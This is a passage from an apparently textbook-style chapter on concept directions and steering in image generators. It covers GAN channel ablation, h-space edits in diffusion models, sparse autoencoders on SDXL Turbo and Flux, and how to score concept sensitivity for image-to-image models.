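Researchers can add a concept direction to the activations inside a generator and look at the resulting image, rather than combining scores as concept algebra does. A step towards "striped" can put stripes on a generated horse, whereas in a classifier it changes only an output score. The visible result of this intervention is persuasive, but it can lead people to conclude more about how the model normally works than the experiment has tested.

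### Switching channels off and on

The approach dates from when generative adversarial networks (GANs) led the field. A GAN's generator trains against a discriminator, as pix2pix's does, but it starts from a list of random numbers $z$ instead of a picture. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied generators that draw scenes such as churches, kitchens and conference rooms. They split each generator at a layer with activation $r$. The later layers compute the whole picture from $r$, so $r$ must contain the information about every door and tree in it. They wanted to know whether a few channels carried that information.

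They first looked for channels that matched objects. They enlarged a channel's grid of activations to the size of the picture, marked the positions above a threshold, and compared the marked area with a segmentation network's outline of the object. They scored the match as the overlap between the two areas divided by the total area covered by either. One channel in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, although the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint. In a living-room generator with 14 convolutional layers, many channels in layers 4 to 7 matched objects, while those from layer 10 onwards matched edges, materials and colours.

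A channel can match trees without causing them, so Bau and colleagues then forced sets of channels $U$ off, by setting them to zero, or on, by setting them to a fixed value typical of the object. They defined the average causal effect on an object $c$ as

$$\delta_{U\to c}=\mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{on}})]-\mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{off}})]$$

Here $s_c$ is the segmentation network's output, which is 1 where the network detects the object and 0 elsewhere. If trees cover 30% of the tested positions with the channels on and 5% with them off, the effect is 0.25, before correcting for how common trees are.

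Switching off 20 of a layer's 512 channels removed most of the people, curtains or windows from conference rooms, depending on which 20 the researchers chose. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely disappeared. Windows were just as hard to remove from bedrooms, perhaps because nearly every bedroom in the training pictures had one. Context also limited what the researchers could add. The same 20 door channels added doors to buildings, in a size and style that suited each wall, but not to the sky or trees, where later layers evidently cancelled the change.

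The most practical result was a way to reduce visual defects. The researchers spent about ten minutes picking out the 20 channels most active in pictures with obvious defects, then switched them off. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones, fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random channels left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired pictures to the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the random control.

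### The bottleneck of a diffusion model

Many diffusion models use a U-Net as the denoiser. Like pix2pix, a U-Net narrows to a small grid in the middle and has skip connections around it. *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2022) proposed editing pictures through the activations at this narrowest point, the bottleneck, and called the space of these activations h-space. In one face generator, a picture has 196,608 numbers and the bottleneck has 8 × 8 × 512 = 32,768 activations, which are recomputed at every denoising step.

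Their method depends on how a single step works. The sampler uses the denoiser's noise prediction $\epsilon$ for the current picture $x_t$ twice, to estimate the clean picture and to put back a slightly smaller amount of noise:

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\underbrace{\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}}_{P_t}+\underbrace{\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon}_{D_t}$$

Changing $\epsilon$ in both $P_t$ and $D_t$ has little effect because the two changes nearly cancel. If $\alpha_t$ is 0.500 and $\alpha_{t-1}$ is 0.505, a shift of 1 in $\epsilon$ changes the $P_t$ term by −0.711 and the $D_t$ term by +0.704, a net change of −0.007. Kwon and colleagues therefore add an offset $\Delta h_t$ to the bottleneck activation only when computing $P_t$, and compute $D_t$ from the unchanged activation. They do this only in the early steps, which determine the main content of the picture.

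The cancellation does not prevent edits, since small changes can add up over many steps. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) added offsets to both terms and still obtained edits, though weaker ones. This version needs one pass through the denoiser per step instead of two.

Kwon and colleagues reported that h-space is linear, so scaling an offset changes the attribute by a corresponding amount, and offsets for several attributes can be added. They trained an offset for smiling and showed faces whose smiles grew as they increased its scale. A negative scale had the opposite effect, although they had not trained for it. Adding the offsets for "young" and "sad" produced both changes.

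They also reported that one offset has the same effect on different pictures and at different denoising steps. They averaged the offsets from 20 pictures and applied the average to others, then averaged again over the steps and used a single vector throughout. For familiar attributes, both averages gave almost the same pictures as the original offsets. This matters for concept tests because an analyst who needed a separate vector for every picture and step could hardly claim to have found the model's direction for smiling.

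The evidence for these properties is mostly example pictures. Plotting a smile score against the scale of the offset for many faces would be a stricter test of linearity. Kwon and colleagues ran a user study, but it compared the quality of their edits with that of edits made by DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole model for each edit. The 80 participants preferred the h-space edits 94.9% of the time for ordinary facial attributes, 63.1% for changes outside the training data, such as turning a face into a Modigliani portrait, and 76.8% for churches.

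The edits seldom changed a picture's overall style or the objects around the main subject. More recently, *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) found that pictures by different artists form separate clusters in the h-space of a latent diffusion model at several noise levels. The clusters are evidence that h-space contains information about the artist. It is less clear whether one offset can produce a whole style, because a single direction captures brushwork poorly.

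### Directions with and without labels

To find an offset, Kwon and colleagues describe the change in words. They subtract CLIP's vector for "face" from its vector for "smiling face" to get $\Delta T$, and subtract CLIP's vector for the original picture from that for the edited one to get $\Delta I$. Training then minimises

$$1-\frac{\Delta I\cdot\Delta T}{\lVert\Delta I\rVert\,\lVert\Delta T\rVert}$$

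together with a penalty for changing the picture too much. A small network learns to produce the offset from the bottleneck activation and the step number. Training takes about 20 minutes on three graphics processors, and the diffusion model itself stays fixed.

Haas and colleagues instead use what amounts to a difference-of-averages CAV. They score generated faces with an attribute classifier, then use the highest-scoring faces as concept images and the lowest-scoring as comparison images. The direction for smiling stabilized after a few examples, but the same procedure applied to the initial noise needed more than 200.

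The resulting directions were badly entangled. Haas and colleagues edited 100 random faces along each direction, repeated this ten times, and used CLIP to measure the change in five attributes. They then removed from each direction the parts it shared with the others. For two directions, the formula is

$$v_{1\perp2}=v_1-\frac{v_1\cdot v_2}{\lVert v_2\rVert^2}\,v_2$$

The table compares the intended change with the largest unintended one, before and after this correction.

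| Direction | Intended, before | Largest unintended, before | Intended, after | Largest unintended, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | 0.31 (gender) | 0.24 | 0.20 (glasses) |
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.68 (age) | 0.38 | 0.36 (hat) |
| Age | 0.74 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.59 | 0.38 (glasses) |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.58 (age) | 0.39 | 0.20 (smile) |
| Hat | 0.41 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.44 | 0.13 (smile) |

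Before the correction, the "glasses" direction changed apparent age about twice as much as it changed glasses. After the correction, every direction changed its intended attribute more than any other, but the "glasses" direction affected hats almost as much as glasses. CLIP may contribute to these figures, since it could rate a person as older just because of the glasses. Even so, seeing glasses appear in an edited picture does not show that the direction represents glasses alone.

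The simplest approach without labels is principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. For faces, Haas and colleagues found components for pose, gender, age and smiling, while random directions of the same length barely changed the picture. The components were harder to interpret for churches and bedrooms, which are less uniform than aligned photographs of faces. To find finer changes, the researchers also calculated which directions at the bottleneck most change the noise prediction for a particular picture. This produced local edits, such as closing the eyes, that also worked on other faces. *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) uses a related geometric analysis to find directions in the noisy picture itself.

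Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, trained a set of directions to be easy to tell apart. Their system generates a picture, picks a direction and a strength at random, and generates the picture again from the same noise with that change. A second network takes both pictures and predicts the direction and strength. At first the directions turned every picture into the same meaningless pattern, which made the task easy. Zhang and colleagues solved this by adding a discriminator that penalises unrealistic results.

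All these methods can miss information that bypasses the bottleneck. When Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck activations of two generated faces at every step, the faces exchanged features such as gender but kept their backgrounds. The rest of the U-Net, including its skip connections, must have carried the backgrounds.

### Sparse directions in SDXL Turbo

Text-to-image models produce far more varied pictures than a face generator, so a handful of labelled directions covers little of what they do. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on SDXL Turbo, a version of the open model Stable Diffusion XL that can generate a picture in one to four steps. Its U-Net has 11 transformer blocks, groups of layers that bring in information from the prompt. The researchers picked the four blocks that most affect the picture and trained an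 SAE on the change each one makes to the activations. They used 1.5 million prompts and 256 positions per picture, which gave 384 million activations per block. Their best SAEs have 5,120 directions and use 160 at each position.

To test a direction, they add it at chosen positions. They could paint a "tiger texture" direction over a pirate's face, for example, and leave the rest of the picture alone. By trying many directions in this way, they arrived at a rough division of labour:

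- **down.2.1**, on the way into the bottleneck, affects composition, including which objects appear and how large they are.
- **mid.0**, in the bottleneck, has subtle effects that are hard to describe.
- **up.0.0**, just after the bottleneck, adds local details such as buttons and collars.
- **up.0.1**, the next block, affects colour, texture, lighting and style.

The weak effects of mid.0 suggest that the bottleneck may not be the best place to edit every U-Net. Kwon and colleagues had worked with smaller models and noted that latent diffusion models might behave differently. The comparison isn't exact, because Surkov and colleagues decomposed only what the block adds, not the whole bottleneck activation.

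The SAEs were trained only on one-step generations, yet they reconstructed activations well in SDXL Turbo's four-step mode and in ordinary SDXL, which used 20 steps in this test. The mix of active directions also changed little between steps after the start. This is better evidence of consistency than a few edited faces, although the two models are closely related because SDXL Turbo derives from SDXL.

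Ordinary SDXL runs the denoiser twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, and amplifies the difference between the results. Adding the tiger direction to both passes had no visible effect, even at double strength, because the difference stayed much the same. To edit the image, the researchers instead added the direction to the pass with the prompt and subtracted it from the other.

To measure the effects, Surkov and colleagues created RIEBench, a benchmark for edits made through a model's activations. Each example has two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same sentence with a pig. The model generates both pictures from the same noise, and a segmentation network outlines the animals. The researchers then generate the bunny again, adding directions from the pig and usually subtracting directions from the bunny. To choose them,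 they rank each direction $j$ by

$$\gamma_j=\frac{s_j^{\text{pig}}}{\sum_i s_i^{\text{pig}}}-\frac{s_j^{\text{bunny}}}{\sum_i s_i^{\text{bunny}}}$$

where $s_j$ is the direction's average amount inside the outline. A direction that makes up 4% of the pig's total and 1% of the bunny's scores 0.03.

The researchers took the first 50 examples in each of nine categories from an existing editing benchmark and kept the 296 in which both pictures and outlines were correct. The table gives the number of examples and the block that supplied the most directions.

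| Edit | Examples | Main block |
|---|---|---|
| Change object | 36 | up.0.0 |
| Add object | 27 | up.0.0 |
| Delete object | 43 | up.0.0 |
| Change content | 21 | up.0.0 |
| Change pose | 20 | up.0.0 |
| Change colour | 30 | up.0.1 |
| Change material | 26 | up.0.1 |
| Change background | 46 | up.0.1 |
| Change style | 47 | up.0.1 |

The composition block, down.2.1, supplied few directions in any category. This surprised the researchers because the block had strong effects in their manual tests. The design may explain the result, because two pictures that share their noise and most of their prompt probably have nearly the same composition, and the directions for composition therefore cancel out in the ranking.

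RIEBench scores an edit on how well the result matches the new prompt, according to CLIP, and how much it visibly changes the original picture. For the same amount of visible change, SAE directions matched the prompt better than single neurons did in eight of the nine categories. They also beat a simple steering method that transfers the whole activation inside the outline. The exception was deleting objects, where the object often moved elsewhere. Simple steering still worked well, and the SAE results approached it as the researchers transferred more directions, as expected, since all the directions together rebuild most of the activation. The benefit of the SAE is that it lets researchers transfer only part of the activation.

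### Directions in diffusion transformers

Researchers still use h-space editing. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) starts from the same offsets in the early denoising steps, and *CASL* (2026), which aligns sparse directions with named concepts, uses Kwon and colleagues' procedure as a baseline. But many current generators are diffusion transformers, which keep a full sequence of tokens from the first layer to the last and so have no bottleneck to edit.

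Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on Flux, a 12-billion-parameter diffusion transformer. Their first attempts failed, with over 99% of the SAE's directions almost never becoming active. A few dozen directions accounted for most of the variation in the activations. Rescaling the activations so that they varied equally in every direction brought the share of inactive SAE directions below 30%.

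To judge the directions, the researchers showed a multimodal language model the pictures that activated each one most strongly, asked it for a description, and then had it decide which further pictures fitted that description. SAE directions did better than neurons overall, though a few neurons scored extremely well. A second method, which builds its directions from activations in the training data and takes only minutes, scored about the same as the SAE. The automatic score did not capture a difference that was visible on inspection. The second method's directions mostly represented colours, textures and regions of the picture, while the SAE's represented objects such as hats and faces.

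Adding SAE directions to Flux changed its pictures only if the prompt was already related to the concept. A direction for anime style changed pictures for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Shabalin and colleagues suggest that a direction may work only within a limited part of the activation space. This result resembles Bau and colleagues' failure to add doors to the sky, and it seems to conflict with the claim that one offset has the same effect on every picture. A model trained only on faces may have too little variety to reveal the problem. Subtracting directions was less effective and could remove only small details.

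The results of steering also depended on timing and layer. Shabalin and colleagues steered in the first five of seven steps, because steering in all seven left visible defects. Surkov and colleagues also trained an SAE on the 18th layer of Flux, and obtained good edits by adding a direction at that layer and every later one. Such edits are useful, but because they change so many layers, they provide little evidence of what the 18th layer contributes by itself.

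### Adding a concept layer to a finished generator

A different approach builds named concepts into the generator. C-VCE trained its concept layer and denoiser together. Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, instead leave a trained generator fixed and insert a small autoencoder between two of its layers. The encoder turns the activation $w$ into scores for named concepts plus 40 unnamed numbers, and the decoder rebuilds an activation $w'$ from them. The rest of the generator then runs on $w'$.

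The autoencoder is trained with three kinds of penalty. The first keeps $w'$ and the resulting picture close to the originals. The second makes the concept scores agree with labels from a separate source, such as a classifier or CLIP, so the method needs no labelled photographs. The third applies when a concept is changed at random and the new picture doesn't show the change. To edit a picture, a user swaps two scores. To remove a smile, for example, the user changes "smiling" from 3 to −1 and "not smiling" from −1 to 3, and the decoder computes a new $w'$ using these scores.

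Kulkarni and colleagues also offer a concept controller, which needs less computation and predicts the concepts without a decoder. To add a smile, the controller searches for a small change to $w$ that makes it predict "smiling". The table compares both methods with CBGM, an earlier method that trains a generator from scratch with labelled images. An edit succeeds if another classifier finds the requested concept in a picture that previously lacked it. Training times are in hours on one graphics processor, for a GAN and a diffusion model.

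| Method | Successful edits | FID (lower is better) | Hours, GAN | Hours, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBGM | 25.6% | 9.10 | 50 | 240 |
| Inserted autoencoder | 47.3% | 9.52 | 14 | 29.5 |
| Concept controller | 51.1% | 7.65 | 6 | 8.3 |

Both new methods roughly double the success rate, but about half of the edits still fail. The time savings apply only if someone has already trained the generator, which is realistic for open models.

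With the autoencoder in place, the information for every picture passes through the concept scores, although some information about a smile could also pass through the 40 unnamed numbers. The explanation applies only to the altered generator, since the original never used those scores. The controller, by contrast, is not part of the generator. Its search method comes from adversarial attacks, which find small changes that fool a network, so it was important to have a separate classifier confirm that the pictures had changed.

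### What a successful edit proves

If adding a direction puts stripes on a horse, the direction can cause stripes in that generator and that context, but the generator may normally produce stripes in another way. Suppose the amount of stripes in a picture is $a_1+a_2$, and that in normal use $a_1$ is 3 for zebras and 0 for horses, while $a_2$ is always 0. Adding 3 to $a_2$ gives a horse as many stripes as a zebra. But when the generator produces a zebra normally, setting $a_2$ to zero changes nothing, while setting $a_1$ to zero removes the stripes.

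Removing a direction from ordinary pictures is therefore the better test of whether the model relies on it. Bau and colleagues tested their channels by switching them both on and off, so their early GAN work is stronger on this point than many later demonstrations. Removal often works only partly, as with the styles in *D-Scope*, perhaps because the generator can produce the same concept in other ways. When removal fails, as with the chairs that remained in conference rooms, the model may therefore still have been using the direction.

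Any large enough change to the activations can damage a picture, so when a direction is removed, the concept may disappear along with everything else. Comparing the result with changes of the same length in random directions, or with the removal of random channels as Bau and colleagues did, helps to rule this out. Keeping the activations within the range that the model reaches by itself also helps, for example by setting the amount of a direction to its average in ordinary pictures. Other concepts should be measured at the same time. Without the age and gender scores in Haas and colleagues' test, the "glasses" direction would have looked like a success.

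## Measuring what an image-to-image model responds to

An edited picture can show that a direction changes a generator's output, but analysts need a number to compare concepts or count how many pictures respond. For an image-to-image model, this number is the readout. Once the analyst has chosen a readout, the sensitivity score applies with a small change to its formula. Few tests of this kind have been published, and none seems to cover pix2pix, CycleGAN or a diffusion editor. The score for image-to-image models is therefore derived from the definitions, and experiments on related models support only parts of it.

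### The score for a converter

As with the classifier, we split the converter at a layer. The first part turns the input picture $x$ into an activation $a=f_l(x)$. The second part, $d$, turns the activation into the output picture $y=d(a)$, and the readout $r$ turns that picture into one number. For a CAV $v$ of length 1, the conceptual sensitivity is

$$S(x)=\nabla_a\, r(d(a))\cdot v$$

The original definition doesn't require the number to be a logit. The textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts* notes that TCAV should in theory work for any model that allows a directional derivative. The TCAV score is then the share of input pictures, such as horse photographs, with a positive sensitivity.

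Suppose the readout is a zebra classifier's logit for the converted picture and equals $2a_1-a_2$. Its gradient is (2, −1). A stripe vector of (0.8, 0.6) has a sensitivity of 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.0, and a grass vector of (0, 1) has a sensitivity of −1.0. A small step along the stripe vector therefore raises the logit at the same rate as a small step along the grass vector lowers it. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so the stripe vector points partly in the grass direction. After we remove that part and rescale the rest to length 1, the stripe vector is (1, 0) and its sensitivity is 2.

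Suppose instead that the readout is the greenness of the converted picture and equals $a_2$. The original stripe vector then has a sensitivity of 0.6 and the grass vector 1.0. Grass now has the larger positive effect, although the converter and the vectors have not changed.

The analyst can also do without a readout and show the whole change in the output. If $J$ contains the rate at which each output pixel value changes with each number in the activation, then $Jv$ is a picture-sized list of changes per unit of step. In practice, one can approximate it by decoding $a+\epsilon v$ and $a$, subtracting the second picture from the first and dividing by $\epsilon$. The chain rule connects this map to the score:

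$$S(x)=\nabla_y\, r(y)\cdot(Jv)$$

The readout is a weighted sum of the pixel changes, so changes can cancel. If a step towards stripes changes four neighbouring pixels at rates of 1, −1, 1 and −1, their average brightness has a sensitivity of zero. A readout that subtracts the second and fourth pixels from the first and third has a sensitivity of 4. The map would show the stripes in either case, but a person would have to interpret it, as with a saliency map, and it gives no single number to compare with those of random vectors, so it makes sense to produce both the map and a readout.

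### Choosing the readout

Each readout asks a different question about the horse-to-zebra converter:

| Readout | Question | Possible source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra logit from a separate classifier | Does the concept make the output easier to recognise as a zebra? | The classifier may respond to dry grass |
| CLIP similarity to "a striped animal" | Does the output fit the description better? | CLIP may respond to stripes anywhere in the picture |
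| Edge strength inside the animal's outline | Does the concept add contrast to the coat? | Shadows and the mane also have edges |
| Average colour of the background | Does the concept change the surroundings? | Opposite changes may cancel |

Using a second network to judge the output is an established practice. Isola and colleagues, for example, ran a recognition network on generated street scenes. That network labelled only 80% of pixels correctly in real photographs, so part of any error comes from the recognition network itself. A classifier's logit also depends on both how sensitive the converter is to the concept and how sensitive the classifier is to the resulting change. If the classifier has learned to associate grass with zebras, a converter that adds grass will get a high score.

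*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures how well a direction in an image encoder steers a separate model that describes images in text. The paper notes that an image-to-image generator such as UnCLIP could replace the text model. The measurement would then depend on the generator as well as the direction.

Regional readouts have a precedent in work on super-resolution networks, which turn a small picture into a larger, sharper one. In *Interpreting Super-Resolution Networks with Local Attribution Maps*, Gu and Dong (2020) added up the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels (the brightness gradients) in one 16 × 16 patch of the output. They did not use pixel values because an output pixel's brightness mostly follows the brightness at the same place in the input, so explaining it would reveal little about how the network reconstructs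 texture.

Gu and Dong then traced the regional readout back to the input pixels with integrated gradients. Their baseline was a blurred copy of the input, which kept its colours but not its fine detail, and they gradually removed the blur along the path. Ordinary gradients were often too small to identify the important pixels, a saturation problem that also affects classifiers. On 150 pictures chosen for their difficulty, networks that used a wider area of the input tended to perform better. The networks also made more use of regular stripes and grids than of complex objects. These results are good evidence that a regional readout can work for a real image-to-image model, although Gu and Dong attributed the readout to pixels rather than concepts.

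A readout may also be unstable. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) describes how to check this for generators with a built-in concept layer by adding a little noise to the generator's input and recording whether the outputs of yes-or-no concept classifiers change. An analyst could do the same with a converter's input photograph. If faint noise changes "striped" to "not striped", a small measured sensitivity to a concept is weak evidence that the converter responds to it.

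### Horses, zebras and paintings

CycleGAN's horse-to-zebra converter is a good candidate for a first test because it is small and has a convenient place to split. For 256 × 256 pixel images, Zhu and colleagues used a generator that halves the grid twice, applies nine residual blocks, each of which adds its result to its own input, and then doubles the grid twice. Between two blocks, the rest of the network receives only a single activation on a 64 × 64 grid.

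Choosing a probe set is harder for an image-to-image model than for a classifier. The converter was trained on photographs of horses, so striped shirts and awnings may produce activations unlike any that occur in normal use. A vector fitted to striped inputs represents stripes already in the photograph, and the converter may use a different direction to draw new ones.

To find that direction, the analyst could compare activations at positions where the converted animal is striped with those at positions where it stays plain. Both sets of positions should be on the animal, or the vector will mostly separate horses from backgrounds. Because the analyst chose the examples by their output, a positive sensitivity for a stripe readout would be almost guaranteed. Checking whether the vector also changes the grass or the animal's shape would be more informative.

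To investigate why the converter fails on a horse with a rider, the analyst could fit a vector that separates horses with riders from similar horses without them. The analyst would then take a step along that vector and measure the striping inside the rider's outline. If a step towards "rider" reduces the stripes on the person, the converter represents riders to some extent but responds to them too weakly. If the step has no more effect than one along a random vector, the result would fit Zhu and colleagues' explanation that the training photographs contained no riders.

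When the converter turns photographs into paintings, the readout has to measure style. For a comparison with an older method, Zhu and colleagues represented a collection's style by averaging the Gram matrices of its pictures. The distance between the output's Gram matrix and such an average could be a readout for colour and texture, but it would miss composition. A Monet classifier's logit could reflect composition, but it might also respond to water or gardens because Monet often painted them. A "water" vector could then score highly without changing the brushwork.

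Converting paintings to photographs, the reverse task, allows a test with a partly known answer, as in the caption experiment for classifiers. An analyst could train two converters, one with the colour penalty that Zhu and colleagues added to prevent unwanted sunsets and one without it. The analyst could then fit a "blue sky" vector in each and use the blueness of the output's sky as the readout. The converter with the penalty should have a larger share of positive sensitivities, because its output colours should follow those of the painting. If the score didn't show this difference, it would be hard to trust on subtler concepts.

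### Car shapes and predicted drag

The closest experiments with CAVs used autoencoders, which rebuild their input instead of converting it. In *Concept Activation Vectors for Generating User-Defined 3D Shapes*, Druc, Balu and colleagues (2022) trained an autoencoder on about three-quarters of a set of 1,165 cars, each represented by 6,146 points. The encoder reduced each car's 18,438 coordinates to eight numbers. They first defined a sensitivity for every output coordinate, the equivalent of the map $Jv$, but considered it "not particularly interesting". They instead trained a second network to predict the car's drag coefficient, a measure of air resistance, from the eight numbers.

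Druc and colleagues fitted vectors for sports cars and sedans using nine examples of each, and vectors for boxy and rounded shapes using 30 random cuboids and 30 random ellipsoids. Steps towards less streamlined shapes tended to increase the predicted drag, most clearly when they compared cuboids directly with ellipsoids. The comparison of sports cars with sedans did not follow this pattern. The researchers suggest that sedans may be more aerodynamic than expected, or that the model represents the concept poorly. The vector may also be inaccurate, because it was fitted using only nine examples of each. All the vectors passed a two-sided t-test, but refitting the sports car vector changed which cars matched it best.

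The choice of comparison images visibly affected the decoded shapes. Steps towards "sport" gave larger cars with a wider base when the comparison shapes were sedans than when they were random cars. The researchers also trained autoencoders on ellipsoids with a bump of random height. When all the ellipsoids had the same proportions, a vector fitted to high bumps and random shapes controlled the height well. When the proportions varied, they had to fit the vector to high and low bumps to change the height alone.

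This work demonstrates a useful readout, but it tests only part of the converter formula. The drag network takes the eight numbers as input, not the finished car, so the score leaves out the decoder. A vector could raise the predicted drag even if it made no difference to the car the decoder produces. For a converter, the readout has to be computed from the output picture.

### Findings on chest X-rays

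Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, included the decoder and showed the whole change. They took an existing autoencoder for chest X-rays and fitted each CAV to 250 images with a finding, such as an enlarged heart, and 250 without it. They then added the vector to an image's activation, separately subtracted it from the same activation, and decoded both results. They mapped where the decoded images differed from the original.

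They evaluated the maps by comparing them with boxes drawn around the finding, using the same overlap measure as Bau and colleagues. The table compares latent shift, an earlier method that follows the gradient of a disease classifier, with the average of several CAVs from the NIH dataset.

| Finding | Latent shift | Averaged CAV |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.286 | 0.363 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.143 | 0.050 |
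| Mass | 0.141 | 0.064 |
| Collapsed lung tissue | 0.096 | 0.039 |
| Nodule | 0.0088 | 0.0004 |

The CAV did better only for the enlarged heart, and this advantage disappeared with vectors from another dataset, CheXpert, which reached 0.219. For small findings, adding the vector often produced no meaningful change. Maksudov and colleagues suggest that this is because the autoencoder reproduces small details poorly, and because small findings can appear in different parts of the lung, while the heart is always in roughly the same place.

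Both reasons matter for converters. A decoder that cannot draw a nodule will not respond to a nodule vector, even if the vector separates the examples well. A fixed vector also has trouble representing something that changes position. For example, a vector learned from images with stripes always on the left may not represent stripes elsewhere. The overlap for the heart may be somewhat inflated, because almost any change near the middle of the chest would count towards it.

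The vectors did contain some stable information. For collapsed lung tissue, vectors fitted to different batches of NIH images had an average cosine similarity of 0.27, and the averaged vectors from the two datasets had a similarity of 0.41. Random vectors had similarities close to zero, so both values are well above chance, but the fitted vectors still point in noticeably different directions.

### How large a step to take

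The sensitivity describes a tiny step, while a visible edit needs a larger one whose best size varies between pictures. Luo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Lancet*, estimate this size by first working out how much of each concept is present. They express the source representation $v_{\text{src}}$ as a weighted sum of concept vectors plus a remainder:

$$v_{\text{src}}=Dw+e$$

The columns of $D$ are the concept vectors, $w$ contains their amounts, and $e$ is the remainder they do not explain. A penalty on large amounts keeps most of them near zero. To edit the picture, the method replaces the old concept's column with the new concept's and keeps the amounts. If the source is 0.8 times "cat" plus 0.5 times "grass" plus a remainder, changing the cat into a dog gives 0.8 times "dog" plus the same grass and remainder.

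The researchers used language models to generate 5,078 concepts and about 30 descriptions of each, then averaged the descriptions' vectors to get each concept's vector. They tested the method on PIE-Bench, a set of editing tasks, with two diffusion editors that normally add a concept vector without estimating its amount. In the table, structural change measures how much the edit disturbs the original picture's layout, and caption match is the CLIP similarity between the edited image and the new caption.

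| Editor | Structural change (lower is better) | Caption match (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| P2P-Zero | 53.0 | 23.2 |
| P2P-Zero with Concept Lancet | 15.9 | 23.8 |
| InfEdit | 27.2 | 24.8 |
| InfEdit with Concept Lancet | 14.0 | 24.9 |

The main benefit was less change to the rest of the picture. A longer list of concepts also helped. With P2P-Zero, a measure of visible change fell from 135.6 with five concepts to 72.9 with 30, probably because a short list forces the method to attribute features of missing concepts to the ones on the list.

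Luo and colleagues also used CLIP similarity to measure the effect of finite steps. They added the vector for "watercolor" to every picture in PIE-Bench and measured each picture's similarity to that word before and after. The average rose from 12.4 to 18.3 for natural images and from 15.2 to 18.1 for artificial ones, which may have looked more like paintings to begin with. Adding the vector therefore had the intended effect, although these figures do not measure what else changed.

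When "green" was added to an apple, the method set the strength to 0.586. The colour was visible at 0.6, a brown patch appeared at 0.9, and the apple was no longer recognisable at 1.5. An analyst could not have predicted this sequence from any gradient at the starting point, and so should also calculate the readout at several step sizes.

The estimated amount of a concept does not always depend on the picture. According to the supplement to *Concept Lancet*, one version of the method decomposes the caption's representation, so two pictures with the same caption and list of concepts would get the same estimate. The other version decomposes the denoiser's score, which also depends on the picture. The method also struggles to move objects or change their number, perhaps because neither corresponds to adding more of a concept.

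### A network that labels heart scans

The closest published test of an image-to-image model used a U-Net that turns a heart scan into a map of the heart's structures. In *Interpretability of a Deep Learning Model*, Janik, Dodd and colleagues (2021) trained it to label the left ventricle, the right ventricle and the heart muscle. The scans came from 100 people who were either healthy or had one of four heart conditions.

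They found concepts with ACE, the method of Ghorbani and colleagues, by sorting patches of the scans into 65 groups according to their activations at the network's middle layer. They chose 18 of the groups as concepts and calculated TCAV scores for the conditions. One concept, which partly represented the right ventricle, scored 0.48 for patients who had had a heart attack, 0.23 for those with thickened heart muscle and 0.26 for those with an abnormal right ventricle.

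These scores are hard to interpret because the network has no output for any disease. They can only describe how some number computed from the label map responds to a concept in each group of patients. If that number is the area labelled as right ventricle, a score of 0.23 means a step towards the concept enlarges this area in only 23% of cases. If it is the network's error, the same score means the step makes the map worse in only 23% of cases.

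The network also labelled the right ventricle poorly in new patients. On a scale where 100 is perfect overlap with the experts' outlines, the better of two versions averaged 53, compared with 80 on its training data, so even a well-defined score would describe a rather weak model. The study shows that the procedure can run on a network whose output is a grid, but it provides little evidence that the scores are accurate.

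### Connections that bypass the tested layer

A U-Net's middle layer is a risky place to test a concept because of the skip connections around it. If $s$ stands for the activations that these connections carry, the output is $d(a,s)$. The usual sensitivity changes $a$ and holds $s$ fixed. But when stripes appear in the input picture, they may move $a$ along $v$ and $s$ along some other direction $u$. The full effect on the readout is then

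$$\nabla_a r\cdot v+\nabla_s r\cdot u$$

If the first term is 1 and the second is 3, a test at the middle layer measures only a quarter of the effect. The terms can also have opposite signs, and then the test can give the wrong sign for the whole model.

An analyst can combine the middle activation with those carried by the skip connections and fit a single CAV to the result, but this vector will be very long and need more examples. Testing each connection separately is easier and shows which connections matter. Cutting the connections would not solve the problem, because it would produce a different and much worse model.

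In *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections*, Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues (2025) transferred activations from one picture's generation to another's in Stable Diffusion. In one example, they transferred the activations of a group of skip connections from an elephant picture to a zebra picture. The result had the elephant's outline and savannah background, with the zebra's stripes and colours. Two of the connections in that group accounted for most of the spatial structure.

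Transferring the bottleneck activation in Stable Diffusion had almost no visible effect, whereas the same kind of exchange in the face generator that Haas and colleagues studied changed features such as gender. The Stable Diffusion evidence is mostly example pictures, but it is a strong reason not to choose the bottleneck by default. Testing for "striped" and testing for an animal's shape may require different layers of the same model.

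The division between style and content was incomplete. When Schaerf and colleagues turned a horse picture into an Impressionist painting, the horse kept its shape and posture, but a field of poppies appeared around it. A style readout of the whole picture would include the poppies, so restricting it to the horse would come closer to measuring the brushwork.

### Many denoising steps

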